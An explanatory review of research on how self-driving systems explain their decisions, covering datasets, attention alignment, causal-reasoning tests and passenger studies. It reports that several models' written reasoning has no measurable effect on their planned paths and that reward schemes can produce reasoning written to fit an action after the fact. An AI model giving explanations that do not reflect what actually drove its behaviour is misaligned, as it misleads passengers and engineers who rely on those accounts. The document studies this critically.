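The answer can also change during a single stop. If the light turns green and the vehicle ahead doesn't move, that vehicle becomes the only thing keeping the ego vehicle stopped, and its responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1. A passenger who had been told only about the light would expect the ego vehicle to start moving.

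## Why do explanations in words name a plausible cause instead of the real one?

The instructor who drove through London gave his own reasons while driving. Such records are rare, and many systems that explain driving in words have learned from explanations by people who only watched a video of it. These systems can become good at giving the reason an onlooker would give, but that reason may differ from the driver's and need not be connected to what a planner relied on.

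### Reasons from people who watched

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a collection of 6,984 dashboard-camera videos for training and testing such systems. The videos show about 77 hours of human driving, mostly in cities. The researchers hired online workers who knew American traffic rules and asked them to imagine they were driving instructors. For each of more than 26,000 actions, a worker wrote what the driver did in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping").

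Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are rationalisations, since no worker had access to the driver's thoughts. They are often good guesses, because what is visible on the road usually explains what a driver did. The reason for a stop at the junction is harder to guess. A worker who sees a red light, a braking car and a pedestrian will probably write "because the light is red", but the video may not show whether the driver had noticed the light or was following the car ahead.

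Suppose that workers name the light for 80% of such stops and the lead car for the other 20%, and that nothing in the picture separates the two groups. A model trained on their sentences will match them most often by always naming the light. It will agree with the workers 80% of the time, although in the earlier numerical example only 128 of the 288 stops with both causes present (44%) depended on the light. Training on more sentences from onlookers would help the model predict what onlookers write without making it better at finding causes. A person was driving in every BDD-X video, so no sentence in the dataset describes what a driving model relied on.

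### Tying the words to the driving network

Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation draws on the driving network's internal state, while a rationalisation justifies the network's output afterwards. To compare them, they trained one network to predict the car's acceleration and change of course from video, and then kept it fixed while they trained a second network to write the explanations. The second network always received the predicted action. It came in three versions:

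- With strong alignment, it saw the image only through the driving network's attention map.
- With weak alignment, it had its own attention map, and training penalised differences between the two maps.
- For rationalisations, it had its own attention map and no penalty.

They scored the sentences with CIDEr, which counts the one- to four-word sequences that a sentence shares with a human-written reference and gives more weight to rarer ones. They also asked three people to rate the reasons for each of 250 clips.

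| Version | CIDEr score for reasons | Reasons that most judges called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% |
| Rationalisation | 62.0 | 64.0% |

The judges' figures differ by nine clips at most, which could easily be chance. The CIDEr scores differ more, but the two aligned versions in the table also used a driving network with a more concentrated attention map. When all three versions used the same driving network, strong alignment raised the score only from 62.0 to 62.2, and weak alignment to 64.2.

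In one example, the driving network's attention was on the vehicle in front. The aligned versions' explanation was that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalising version's was that the car was turning right. Alignment should make explanations match the driving network's attention in this way, but the judges gave the lowest rating to the version most tightly linked to that network. Kim and colleagues suggest that the driving network also attends to places where a stop sign might be, which could cause errors in the network that generates the sentences. The judges checked only whether a reason fitted the video, so they couldn't reward a closer link to the driving network.

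Attention is also weak evidence of what the network relied on. Kim and Canny had already found that more than half of the highlighted clusters had no appreciable effect on steering, and the 2018 study left their filter for removing such clusters to future work. The explanations were also always trained to match an onlooker's reason. If the network attended to the lead car but the onlooker had named the light, training pushed the explanation towards the light.

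### What a text score can't detect

If the human reference is "because the light is red", the false sentence "because the light is green" shares four of its five words with the reference, all in a row. The true sentence "because the signal has turned red" shares only three of its six words, with no more than two in a row. CIDEr reduces this problem by giving unusual words extra weight, but the score is still calculated without using the scene or the driving model. If the reference names the wrong cause, a correct explanation will lose points.

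One of Kim and colleagues' checks shows how high a reason can score just because it is a common one for the action. They found 165 clips for which two workers had described the action in identical words. The two workers' reasons for the same clip scored 201 when compared with each other. A reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 137, about two thirds as much.

### A causal graph inside a captioning network

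Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCAM*, try to stop a captioning network from learning spurious links between what a video shows and what people write about it. Their starting point is a graph of driving states. A car begins in a safe state, such as moving steadily. The environment then changes, perhaps because a light turns red, and the driver acts to reach a new safe state. The graph also includes the danger W that would arise if the driver did nothing:

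W = F_W(Z | U_s, do(Y = ∅))

Here Z is the environment, U_s is the vehicle's initial state, and do(Y = ∅) means the driver takes no action. This is a sensible way to think about reasons for braking. At the junction, it would rule out the pedestrian on the kerb, since driving on would not endanger someone who stays there. It would not separate the light from the lead car as causes, because ignoring either is dangerous.

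However, the network doesn't carry out this calculation. It extracts features from the start of the clip, the last frame and the whole clip, and passes them through layers that correspond to parts of the graph. It joins the results into one vector, H, and uses that to reweight the original features F_ori:

F = softmax(W_H H + b_H) ⊙ F_ori

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each feature by its own weight, which is an attention mechanism. No step simulates the car driving on without braking, and training includes no check that the layer for danger represents danger. Cheng and colleagues' formula for choosing the key factors adds up ordinary conditional probabilities, which confounding distorts.

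A second component penalises the total strength of the links between visual features and words:

L_sparse = λ Σ_i Σ_j |V_ij|

V_ij is the link between feature i and word j, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty encourages the network to drop links that do little to improve its captions. But a spurious link can improve the captions a great deal, for example if pedestrians are at the kerb during most stops, and the network will keep such a link.

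The table compares the reasons that several networks generated for BDD-X clips. ADAPT, an earlier captioning network, is the baseline, and DriveGPT4 and RAG-Driver are built on much larger language models. BLEU-4 and METEOR also measure similarity to the human text.

| Network | Parameters | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.62 billion | 75.5 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| MCAM | 0.89 billion | 94.1 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
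| DriveGPT4 | 7.85 billion | 102.7 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| RAG-Driver | 7.08 billion | 109.1 | 11.1 | 14.8 |

MCAM clearly outperforms ADAPT on two of the three measures, and it is far smaller than the two networks that beat it. The causal module seems to help, because adding it to the rest of the network raised CIDEr from 79.8 to 92.9. But it also added about 40 million parameters, which might explain the gain. Testing a module of the same size without the causal graph would show whether the graph itself helped.

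Even if it did, the scores would show only that MCAM predicts human captions better. RAG-Driver, which has the highest scores, looks up similar scenes, so its success may be partly due to the same effect as the borrowed reasons. On a second dataset, CoVLA, MCAM raised CIDEr from 236.9 to 275.4, but a language model helped write the reference captions there. Cheng and colleagues point out a case in which it got the vehicle's direction wrong.

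One of their examples closely resembles the junction scene. MCAM attributed a stop to the car in front, whose brake lights were on. Cheng and colleagues think the red traffic light was the more likely cause, and that the brake lights may have interfered with the model's inference. The causal module was meant to prevent this kind of mistake. A direct test of the brake lights' influence would be to erase them from the video and see whether MCAM then named the traffic light, but the evaluation consists of caption scores and examples.

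### Does written reasoning steer the vehicle?

In vision-language-action models, the scene influences both the written reasoning and the planned path. The two seem more closely linked in these models because many of them write the reasoning first. But a red light can lead a model to write "the light is red" and also to plan a stop, even if the planning stage never uses the text. Because the scene is a confounder, the tester has to change the words while keeping the scene the same.

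Chembu and colleagues tested a single scene, in which the vehicle accelerates straight through a green light, by replacing the model's reasoning with five different texts. One warned of a pedestrian approaching the crossing, one said the light had turned red and the vehicle must brake at once, and the others called for accelerating, turning left and turning right. If the text controlled the path, the five paths should have diverged. The researchers repeated the test after hiding the camera images, the record of past motion, or both from the model.

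| Inputs available besides the text | Effect of the text on Alpamayo-1.5's path | Effect of the text on OpenREAD's path |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and past motion | None | None |
| Camera images | None | None |
| Past motion | None | Some |
| Neither | None | Clear |

When its cameras show a green light and the text says red, OpenREAD follows the cameras, and it uses the text when it can't see. This is defensible, but it means that OpenREAD's reasoning had no visible influence on the path under normal conditions.

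Alpamayo-1.5's result is more extreme, since the text had no effect even when it was the only source of information left. Either the planning stage does not use the text or the replacement text never reached it. The experiment could not distinguish between these because it had no positive control, such as a text already known to change the path. One scene is also very little evidence, but the result fits Manalu and colleagues' finding that Alpamayo-1.5's path went to the side named in its reasoning about as often as chance would predict.

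This is surprising because NVIDIA designed the Alpamayo models to connect reasons with actions. The models learn from what NVIDIA calls chains of causation, examples that link a driving decision to its reasons. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, point out that people wrote these explanations after watching the driving, so learning from them doesn't show that the model's reasoning influences its decisions. BDD-X has the same limitation.

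A later stage of training rewards the model for good reasoning, a good path and consistency between the two. The model can get the consistency reward by planning a path that follows from its reasoning, or by writing reasoning to fit the path that its camera images and past motion already make likely. Both get the same reward, although the reasoning is a cause of the driving only in the first case.

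### Supplying the reasons from outside

Suryana and colleagues gave models reasons and observed whether their decisions changed. In their scenario, an automated vehicle has been following a cyclist for 24 seconds on a road where double solid lines forbid overtaking. The opposite lane is clear, and most experts in an earlier study recommended overtaking anyway. Three versions of GPT-4.1 received a simulated picture and a written description of the scene, and chose between overtaking and staying behind.

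Some prompts also contained a policy with 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The policy ranked avoiding physical harm first and included guidance on weighing the rest. Without this policy, no model overtook in any of its 30 runs. With it, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step. The smallest model never overtook with the policy alone, but did in 8 runs when the instruction was added.

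The reasons in the prompt clearly changed the decision, but the experiment was close to a test of whether the models follow instructions, because the policy allowed them to weigh other considerations against the law, and without it they obeyed the law. All 13 reasons always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't test the reasons that the models generated for their own decisions.

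The researchers examined 180 explanations from the best-performing version of the prompt, which told the model to explore the benefits and risks of both options before choosing. All 180 mentioned that overtaking was illegal. The reported percentages imply that the model overtook in 93 of these runs and stayed behind in 87. Since the explanations mentioned the law whichever option the model chose, the mention alone doesn't show why it chose that option.

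The second part of the experiment added an oncoming car and varied the circumstances, running each of 120 combinations 30 times. A logistic regression estimated the effect of each change. In the baseline, the oncoming car was 1.7 seconds from a collision, the automated vehicle had followed the cyclist for 12 seconds, no vehicle was waiting behind, the passenger was in no hurry, and the explanation could be any length.

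| Change from the baseline | Predicted probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision with the oncoming car | 74.3% |
| A vehicle is waiting behind | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| The explanation must be a few sentences long | 0.2% |

The model responded strongly and sensibly to the oncoming car. But a hurried passenger made it less likely to overtake, which the researchers hadn't expected, and a longer wait behind the cyclist had no significant effect. An explanation that cited the passenger's hurry or the long wait as the reason for overtaking would sound natural but conflict with the model's average behaviour.

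The length limit had an even larger effect than the oncoming car. It cut the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 66, while the change in time to collision raised them by a factor of about 20. With no other traffic, the limit instead raised overtaking from 77% to 97%. An explanation that mentions only the traffic would leave out this influence. The limit may matter because it leaves less room to reason before deciding. If so, the written reasoning does influence the decision here, but that wouldn't show that the model's final stated reason was the deciding one.

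The limit is also hard to avoid in practice. The model took 17 to 20 seconds to answer without it and about 4 to 6 seconds with it. The researchers used the short form when they connected the model to a moving car in a simulator.

### An exam on causes

A model might name the wrong cause because it can't reason about causes. Chembu and colleagues tested this ability in ten driving models and three general-purpose models, using 7,285 questions about street scenes. Most questions were yes-or-no, and the rest were multiple-choice with four options. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from NVIDIA, did best with 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four of the driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5 with 36.9%. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't read it, which lowered some scores.

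The table shows seven of the 18 types of question.

| What the question asks | Score from guessing | Average model | Best model | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which shared cause lies behind several influences on the vehicle? | 25% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 30.5% |
| Which variables must an analyst adjust for to isolate one effect? | 25% | 61.2% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Would the behaviour change without this one cause? | 50% | 57.5% | 71.4% | 41.3% |
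| Would this cause have been enough by itself? | 50% | 54.0% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Does learning of one cause make another less necessary? | 50% | 44.9% | 72.5% | 66.4% |
| Is this conspicuous but irrelevant object affecting the vehicle? | 50% | 40.7% | 94.1% | 16.7% |
| Is this object a cause now, or could it only become one? | Varies | 35.5% | 65.6% | 25.1% |

The best models are very good at identifying confounders and choosing what to adjust for. The questions that test this are the most technical, but they are multiple choice with four options, and the shared cause may often be obvious, such as a traffic light. There were also few such questions. The reported percentages are consistent with 59 about confounders and 22 about adjustment.

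Redundant causes, like the red light and the stopped car at the junction, are much harder. On the third question in the table, which tests for them, the average model did little better than guessing, and even the best was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The fifth question tests explaining away, the principle that once one sufficient cause of a vehicle's stop is known, there is less reason to suppose a second. The models that were strongest overall did badly on it (Cosmos-Reason-2 scored 28.9%), while three of the weakest scored between 66% and 73%. Chembu and colleagues suggest that the weak models did well because they tend to say "no", which is often the right answer. But "no" was also correct when the question was whether removing an irrelevant object would change the vehicle's behaviour, and there the same three models scored only 24% to 38%, so they may instead tend to say "yes".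 In either case, the scores on yes-or-no questions partly reflect that tendency.

The models did worst when they had to reject a conspicuous background object as a cause, and nine of the 13 scored below 50%. On average, the driving models were 6.8 percentage points more accurate on questions about real causes than on questions about irrelevant objects, while the general-purpose models were 6.5 points less accurate. Training on driving may therefore make a model more likely to treat whatever stands out in a scene as a cause, though a tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern.

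Some driving models score much further below the general-purpose models they were built from than others do. OpenREAD scored 2.3 points below its parent model, and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points below its own. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's consistency reward caused its larger drop, because it may discourage reasoning that doesn't suit a typical path. OpenREAD's training rewarded correct answers separately from the path. The hypothesis is plausible, but it rests on three models that differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't retrain any of them with a different reward.

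### Answering for the human driver or for the planner

Even a perfect score on this exam would not show that a model can explain its own driving, because the correct answers come from graphs of what affected the human driver in the recording. The questions address the model as "you", although a person drove the car through the junction.

Suppose a planner that ignores traffic lights has just crossed on green, and the exam question is whether it would have kept going on red. The truthful answer is yes, but that would be marked wrong. A model could learn to score higher by answering "no", as a competent driver would, but its answer would be false because its driving would not have changed.

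Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan a path under the change each question described. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of these tests, and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34%. WiseAD did best, but its path changed in the right way in only 48.7%. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with how closely a model's normal path matched the human driver's, but with so few models, even a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed.

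The unchanged paths are not conclusive either. The camera images still showed the original scene, and a planner that gives them more weight than a sentence in the prompt may be working well. A fairer test of self-explanation would be to ask the model which object its plan depends on, remove that object from the images and run the planner again. The model's answer could then be checked against the planner's new path instead of the human driver's behaviour.

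The same test applies to explanations that passengers hear during a journey. Daws (2026), in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions*, reported in September that researchers at MIT and Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, had built a system that lets the cars explain their decisions in real time. A real-time explanation can't draw on later events the way MCAM does when it uses the last frame of a clip, but that doesn't guarantee that it gives the real cause of the decision.

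One way to tie an explanation to the real cause is to generate it directly from the quantities that set the vehicle's speed, such as a stop line that the planner has marked as closed. Another is to let a language model propose a reason and then rerun the planner without the object it names. The second method can mislead when the vehicle has two reasons to stop. If a car is stopped ahead at a red light, removing only the light leaves the plan unchanged, so a simple check would reject "because the light is red" even if the planner would have stopped for the light on an empty road.

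## What should a passenger be told when several causes were at work?

Even if an engineer can use such checks to show that the planner would have stopped for the red light alone or for the stopped car alone, a designer still has to decide what to tell the passenger. The vehicle could announce one cause, both causes, or a purpose, such as avoiding a collision.

### The case for a single cause

Zadeh and colleagues argue that a vehicle should tell its passenger only the most important cause of an action. They accept that there are often several, but the vehicle may have to give its explanation during a manoeuvre or just before it, when explanations take more effort to follow. They expect a single cause to reduce mental workload and anxiety and to maintain trust. The vehicle must be able to separate that cause from "confounding context", which they see as difficult for current models.

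Time limits how much a passenger can be told. At 150 words a minute, "Stopping because the light is red" takes 2.4 seconds to say, and adding "and the car ahead has stopped" doubles that. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers another 33 metres in the extra time. But the wording matters as much as the number of causes, since "Red light, stopped car" covers both causes in 1.6 seconds.

The evidence that extra causes add mental load is indirect. Zadeh and colleagues support the claim by citing a systematic review and their own earlier framework for wording explanations. That framework, *PsyLingXAV* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), summarises experiments on when a vehicle should explain itself and what kind of information it should give. Explanations before an action lowered workload more than explanations after it. Giving only the reason produced the most positive emotions, while adding how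 the vehicle was responding ("by braking") raised mental load but improved safety most. Simple explanations worked best as risk rose, which gives some support to naming a single cause. However, none of these comparisons was between explanations with one cause and explanations with two.

The same is true of two experiments that measured workload directly. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compared explanations given seven seconds before an action with those given within a second after it. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) varied the level of awareness that an explanation supported, and whether drivers only saw it or also heard it. The systematic review, *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* (2025), covers 59 articles and lists explanation length among the questions for future research.

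*PsyLingXAV* also draws on the psychology of language. Listeners have limited working memory and tend to assume the simplest sentence structure, so they have to start again when a sentence turns out to have a different one. This is a good reason to avoid complicated grammar, but joining two causes with "and" doesn't make a sentence complicated.

### Sorting explanations by their main cause

Zadeh and colleagues wanted to study how people phrase their reasons in different situations, so they first had to sort explanations by the main factor behind the driving. Their classifier, RACE, assigns each of 16,392 written explanations from BDD-X, the collection of onlookers' accounts, to one of 32 categories, such as obeying a traffic signal, adjusting to nearby vehicles or responding to a pedestrian.

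RACE uses two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, to classify each explanation separately. Each model identifies the main action and its trigger, picks the best category, and gives reasons for rejecting competing factors. If both choose the same category, RACE accepts it. Otherwise, a third model, GPT-4o, also chooses a category, and RACE uses the majority choice. If all three differ, RACE uses GPT-4o's choice.

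Two experts labelled about a tenth of the explanations without seeing each other's answers or the models', then met to settle their disagreements. The table compares RACE's categories with the experts'. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Human labels | RACE's accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90.37% | 0.89 |
| Second expert | 79.88% | 0.76 |
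| Cases where both experts had chosen the same label | 91.45% | 0.91 |
| Labels agreed in discussion | 60.22% | 0.57 |

The figures of 91.45% and 0.91 therefore leave out the explanations that the experts found hardest to classify. The scores are consistent only if the experts initially agreed on about 86% of the explanations and the last row covers the rest. RACE's accuracy over the whole sample would then be about 87%, which is still good for a choice among 32 categories. But its accuracy is lowest where the experts disagreed about what mattered most, which is where a system would most need help choosing a main cause.

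RACE also uses only the text. One of its examples is "The car is stopped because the light is red". The first two models list no competing factors, which is correct for the sentence because it mentions none. Their answer would have been the same if the video had also shown a stopped car and a waiting pedestrian. RACE finds the cause that the annotator stressed, but it cannot check what caused the car's behaviour. A stronger language model given only the sentence would have the same limitation.

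Models can disagree about a sentence even when it states only one cause. In another example, the stated reason for changing to the middle lane is that a vehicle on the left is slowing down. GPT-4o mini classifies this as an anticipatory lane change in preparation for the route. GPT-3.5 Turbo rules out deliberate overtaking and classifies it as an adjustment to a nearby vehicle. GPT-4o gives the same label as GPT-3.5 Turbo because it interprets the lane change as a reaction to the slowing car, with no anticipation. The final label matches the experts' label, but the vote only determines which category best fits the wording. The driver's reason remains uncertain because the sentence doesn't mention whether a turn was coming up.

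Zadeh and colleagues analysed the wording of people's explanations and concluded that vehicles should follow human habits and stress what defines a situation, instead of giving exhaustive detail. The explanations are short, averaging 13.8 words for the action and the reason together. But they show what people write when they watch a video, and the study didn't test what helps a passenger.

### Judges preferred explanations with more causes

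Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, did ask people to judge explanations, and their results count against keeping to one cause. They first showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above. There were 14 scenes, and each person saw seven. The researchers told them where the blue car was going and asked for four kinds of response:

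- a description of what the car did
- an explanation by purpose, saying why it chose these actions over others to reach its goal
- a mechanistic explanation, saying how the scene influenced it
- a counterfactual, describing changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

A second group of 382 people judged 986 of the responses, excluding the descriptions. Each person watched one scene and rated 13 responses to it on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality. The responses and ratings form a public dataset called HEADD.

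Explanations by purpose and mechanistic explanations both scored higher than counterfactuals, but only by about 0.1. Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals, although they used simpler systems, such as one that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. The wording of the request may account for some of the difference in HEADD. People were asked to change the scene, and the judges then rated the result as an explanation of "why the self-driving car behaved as it did". A description of a different scene answers that question only indirectly.

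The quality of an explanation depended more on what the judges saw in it than on which request had produced it. The best predictor of quality was how much the explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions. Explanations that were longer or mentioned more causes also tended to be rated higher. In a scene where the car turns right and stops for pedestrians, the highest-rated example (4.8 out of 5) gives two purposes, obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe. The highest-rated mechanistic example (4.78) gives two causes, the pedestrians and the sharpness of the turn. The explanation "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06.

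This doesn't prove that adding a cause improves an explanation. People who took more care may have written longer, clearer answers that also happened to mention more causes. The judges also read at their own pace, not in a vehicle about to brake, so the experiment can't show whether a second cause would overload a passenger. *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023) reports a smaller comparison with a similar result. Participants watched three scenes from the driver's seat with explanations of varying detail, and more detail generally gave them a better experience and more confidence in the system.

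### Does a purpose avoid the choice?

Suppose the ego vehicle overtakes a slow car on a motorway and the explanation is "to reach the exit sooner". This avoids ranking the events on the road, such as the slow car ahead and the gap that opened in the next lane. It also helps to predict behaviour in many situations because, as Gyevnar and colleagues point out, a goal stays the same when circumstances change. For example, someone who wants to get home will take another road if the usual one is closed.

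But the vehicle had the same exit ahead of it ten minutes earlier, when it stayed in its lane. The purpose explains why it would pass a slow car, but a passenger who hears only the purpose doesn't learn that the slow car triggered the manoeuvre at that moment.

Telling the passenger the purpose of a stop can also imply its cause. At the junction, "to obey the signal" implies that the vehicle stopped because of the light, while "to avoid a collision" implies that it stopped because of the stationary car. "To stop safely" covers both causes, but the passenger can't tell from it when the vehicle will move again.

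A stated purpose can also be false. The people who wrote the explanations for HEADD knew the car's destination but had no access to a planner's calculations, and the study tested how people perceived the explanations. A planner trained by imitation may receive a route command without calculating how much time a manoeuvre would save. An engineer could test the explanation "to reach the exit sooner" by changing the route so that the exit no longer matters and rerunning the planner in the same traffic. If the car still overtakes, that was not the reason. For a planner that compares the outcomes of possible actions, engineers can use a method such as CEMA to look for the purpose in simulated journeys.

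The judges' ratings did not depend on whether the writers had been describing a self-driving car or simply a car, so people seem comfortable with talk of a vehicle's intentions. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that, after an accident, a phrase such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" could draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

### What a wrong reason does to a passenger

If the vehicle does name a cause, it may name the wrong one. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such errors on 232 people with an average age of 23.6. They watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds in which the car explained itself aloud and on the dashboard. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions. In one scene, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second gave the wrong reason, calling the pedestrian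 a cyclist. The third also got the action wrong, with "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road".

The driving was the same in all three versions. Participants rated comfort, satisfaction and confidence from 0 to 10, and chose between relying on the vehicle and taking control. The table gives the averages for the 24 scenes the researchers kept.

| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
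|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the vehicle | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Share choosing to rely on it | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Even when the driving was the same, giving a wrong reason for it halved people's satisfaction and reduced their confidence in the driving. People evidently treat an explanation as evidence of how well the vehicle interprets the road. That inference is sensible if the same software detects objects for both the driving and the explanation, but not if a separate program writes the explanation.

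Kaufman and colleagues recommend getting the description of the car's action right before the reason for it. Their figures don't clearly support this order, because a wrong reason lowered every measure more than adding a wrong action did. But the wrong action was always added to a wrong reason, when ratings were already low, so the comparison isn't fair. When the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash, satisfaction and confidence were each almost half a point lower than when the mistake was harmless.

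A wrong reason reduced comfort more in scenes that people considered difficult to drive, but less in those they considered dangerous. Difficulty and danger usually occurred together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

Participants could see these errors because anyone watching can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, and they also saw the accurate version of each scene. An explanation that gives the wrong cause at the junction is much harder to spot. If a planner that ignores traffic lights stops behind another car, passengers would probably rate "because the light is red" as they would an accurate explanation. Developers therefore can't use passengers' satisfaction to judge whether the system has found the right cause.

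Kaufman and colleagues advise developers to deploy explanations only when they are confident of their accuracy, and otherwise perhaps to give none. The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether giving no explanation is better than giving a wrong one.

### Vague or specific?

A designer who fears naming the wrong cause might prefer a vague explanation, such as "stopping because of traffic". Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested how passengers respond to vagueness. They gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality driving simulator, with spoken explanations:

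- On the vague ride, every cyclist, motorbike and car was a "vehicle", every pedestrian was a "road user", and a traffic light was a "traffic sign" of unstated colour.
- On the second ride, the explanations were specific and one of 22 was wrong, with a car described as a van.
- On the third, they were specific and 12 of 24 were wrong. One said that a green light was switched off.

None of the errors affected the driving, and the vehicle obeyed the rules throughout. During each ride, passengers pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. After each ride, they rated their feelings on seven-point scales.

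| Average per passenger | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Vague explanations didn't make people feel safer than specific ones that were nearly always right. Explanations that were often wrong made people more anxious than either. People also wanted to take over significantly more when explanations were often wrong than when they were vague, but the other differences on that measure could be due to chance.

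Six passengers described the vague explanations as unintelligible, and nobody said this of the specific ones. One passenger wanted to be told whether the light was red or green. Another felt less anxious because the general terms were always correct, which made the vehicle seem to understand its surroundings better, but this reassurance came partly from not hearing about the errors.

Each kind of explanation was paired with a different route through the simulated town, so the route could also have affected passengers' responses. Five passengers mentioned aggressive manoeuvres after the ride with the most errors, compared with one after the ride with vague explanations. The route may have been rougher, or the errors may have made similar driving seem worse. Kaufman and colleagues' experiment makes the second possibility credible, because the driving in that experiment was identical.

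If the results hold, specific explanations are worth giving when they are rarely wrong, but vague ones are better when half of the specific ones would be wrong. The experiment has no data between those error rates, so it doesn't show where vague explanations become better. In the earlier numerical example, a system that always named the light would have been wrong about the 64 of 288 stops (22%) that depended on the lead car alone. Passengers might tolerate more of these errors because they are harder to notice than a pedestrian described as a cyclist, but that would not justify allowing them.

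### Naming two causes or admitting doubt

If tests have shown that the light and the stopped car were each enough to stop the vehicle, they were equally responsible, and it is accurate to name both to the passenger. There is no uncertainty to report, so "probably because of the light" would wrongly suggest that only one of them was a real cause.

In the other position, nobody has established which cause the planner relied on. It is then appropriate to tell the passenger that the cause is uncertain, but a percentage could easily mislead. The light's 56% responsibility in the earlier example is an average over many stops and might not fit the one the passenger has just experienced. The vehicle could instead report what its sensors detect with confidence ("The light is red and the car ahead has stopped"), as long as nobody presents this as the reason the planner stopped the car.

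Even when an explanation names both causes, "and" is ambiguous. It could mean that either cause alone was enough to stop the vehicle, or that the vehicle stopped only because both were present. The difference matters when the light turns green, because if either cause was enough, the vehicle will stay where it is until the car ahead moves. "Waiting for a green light and for the car ahead to move" avoids the ambiguity by stating what has to change, as the commentary system trained in London did when it listed both a green light and a free lane.

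None of the experiments described here compared an explanation giving one cause with an otherwise identical explanation giving two, and none told passengers the system's level of confidence in the cause. Omeiza and colleagues recommend that vehicles communicate their confidence and possible limitations, but their passengers heard no such message. They cite earlier work in which a heartbeat animation showed operators how much uncertainty there was about the automation's abilities and helped them judge how far to trust it. An operator can act on that kind of uncertainty by preparing to take over.

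*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested something closer to a spoken "probably", though with pedestrians. In virtual reality, 26 people stood at a crossing without signals while an approaching vehicle conveyed how confident it was about giving way. An explicit display communicated this better than the vehicle's movement did, and people viewed the vehicle more favourably when it showed high confidence. Admitting doubt to passengers may therefore make them less comfortable. However, the pedestrians were learning what the vehicle was about to do, and pedestrians need that information for their safety more than passengers need to know why a vehicle stopped.

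Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that how satisfied people are with an explanation can differ from how well it helps them predict a system. A direct test could use the same stop at the junction with three announcements: one naming only the light, one naming both the light and the car ahead, and one saying "probably the light". The light would then turn green while the car ahead stayed still, and passengers would say what they expected the vehicle to do. Their answers would show whether mentioning the car ahead had helped, and their performance on another task during the announcement would show how much attention the announcement took.
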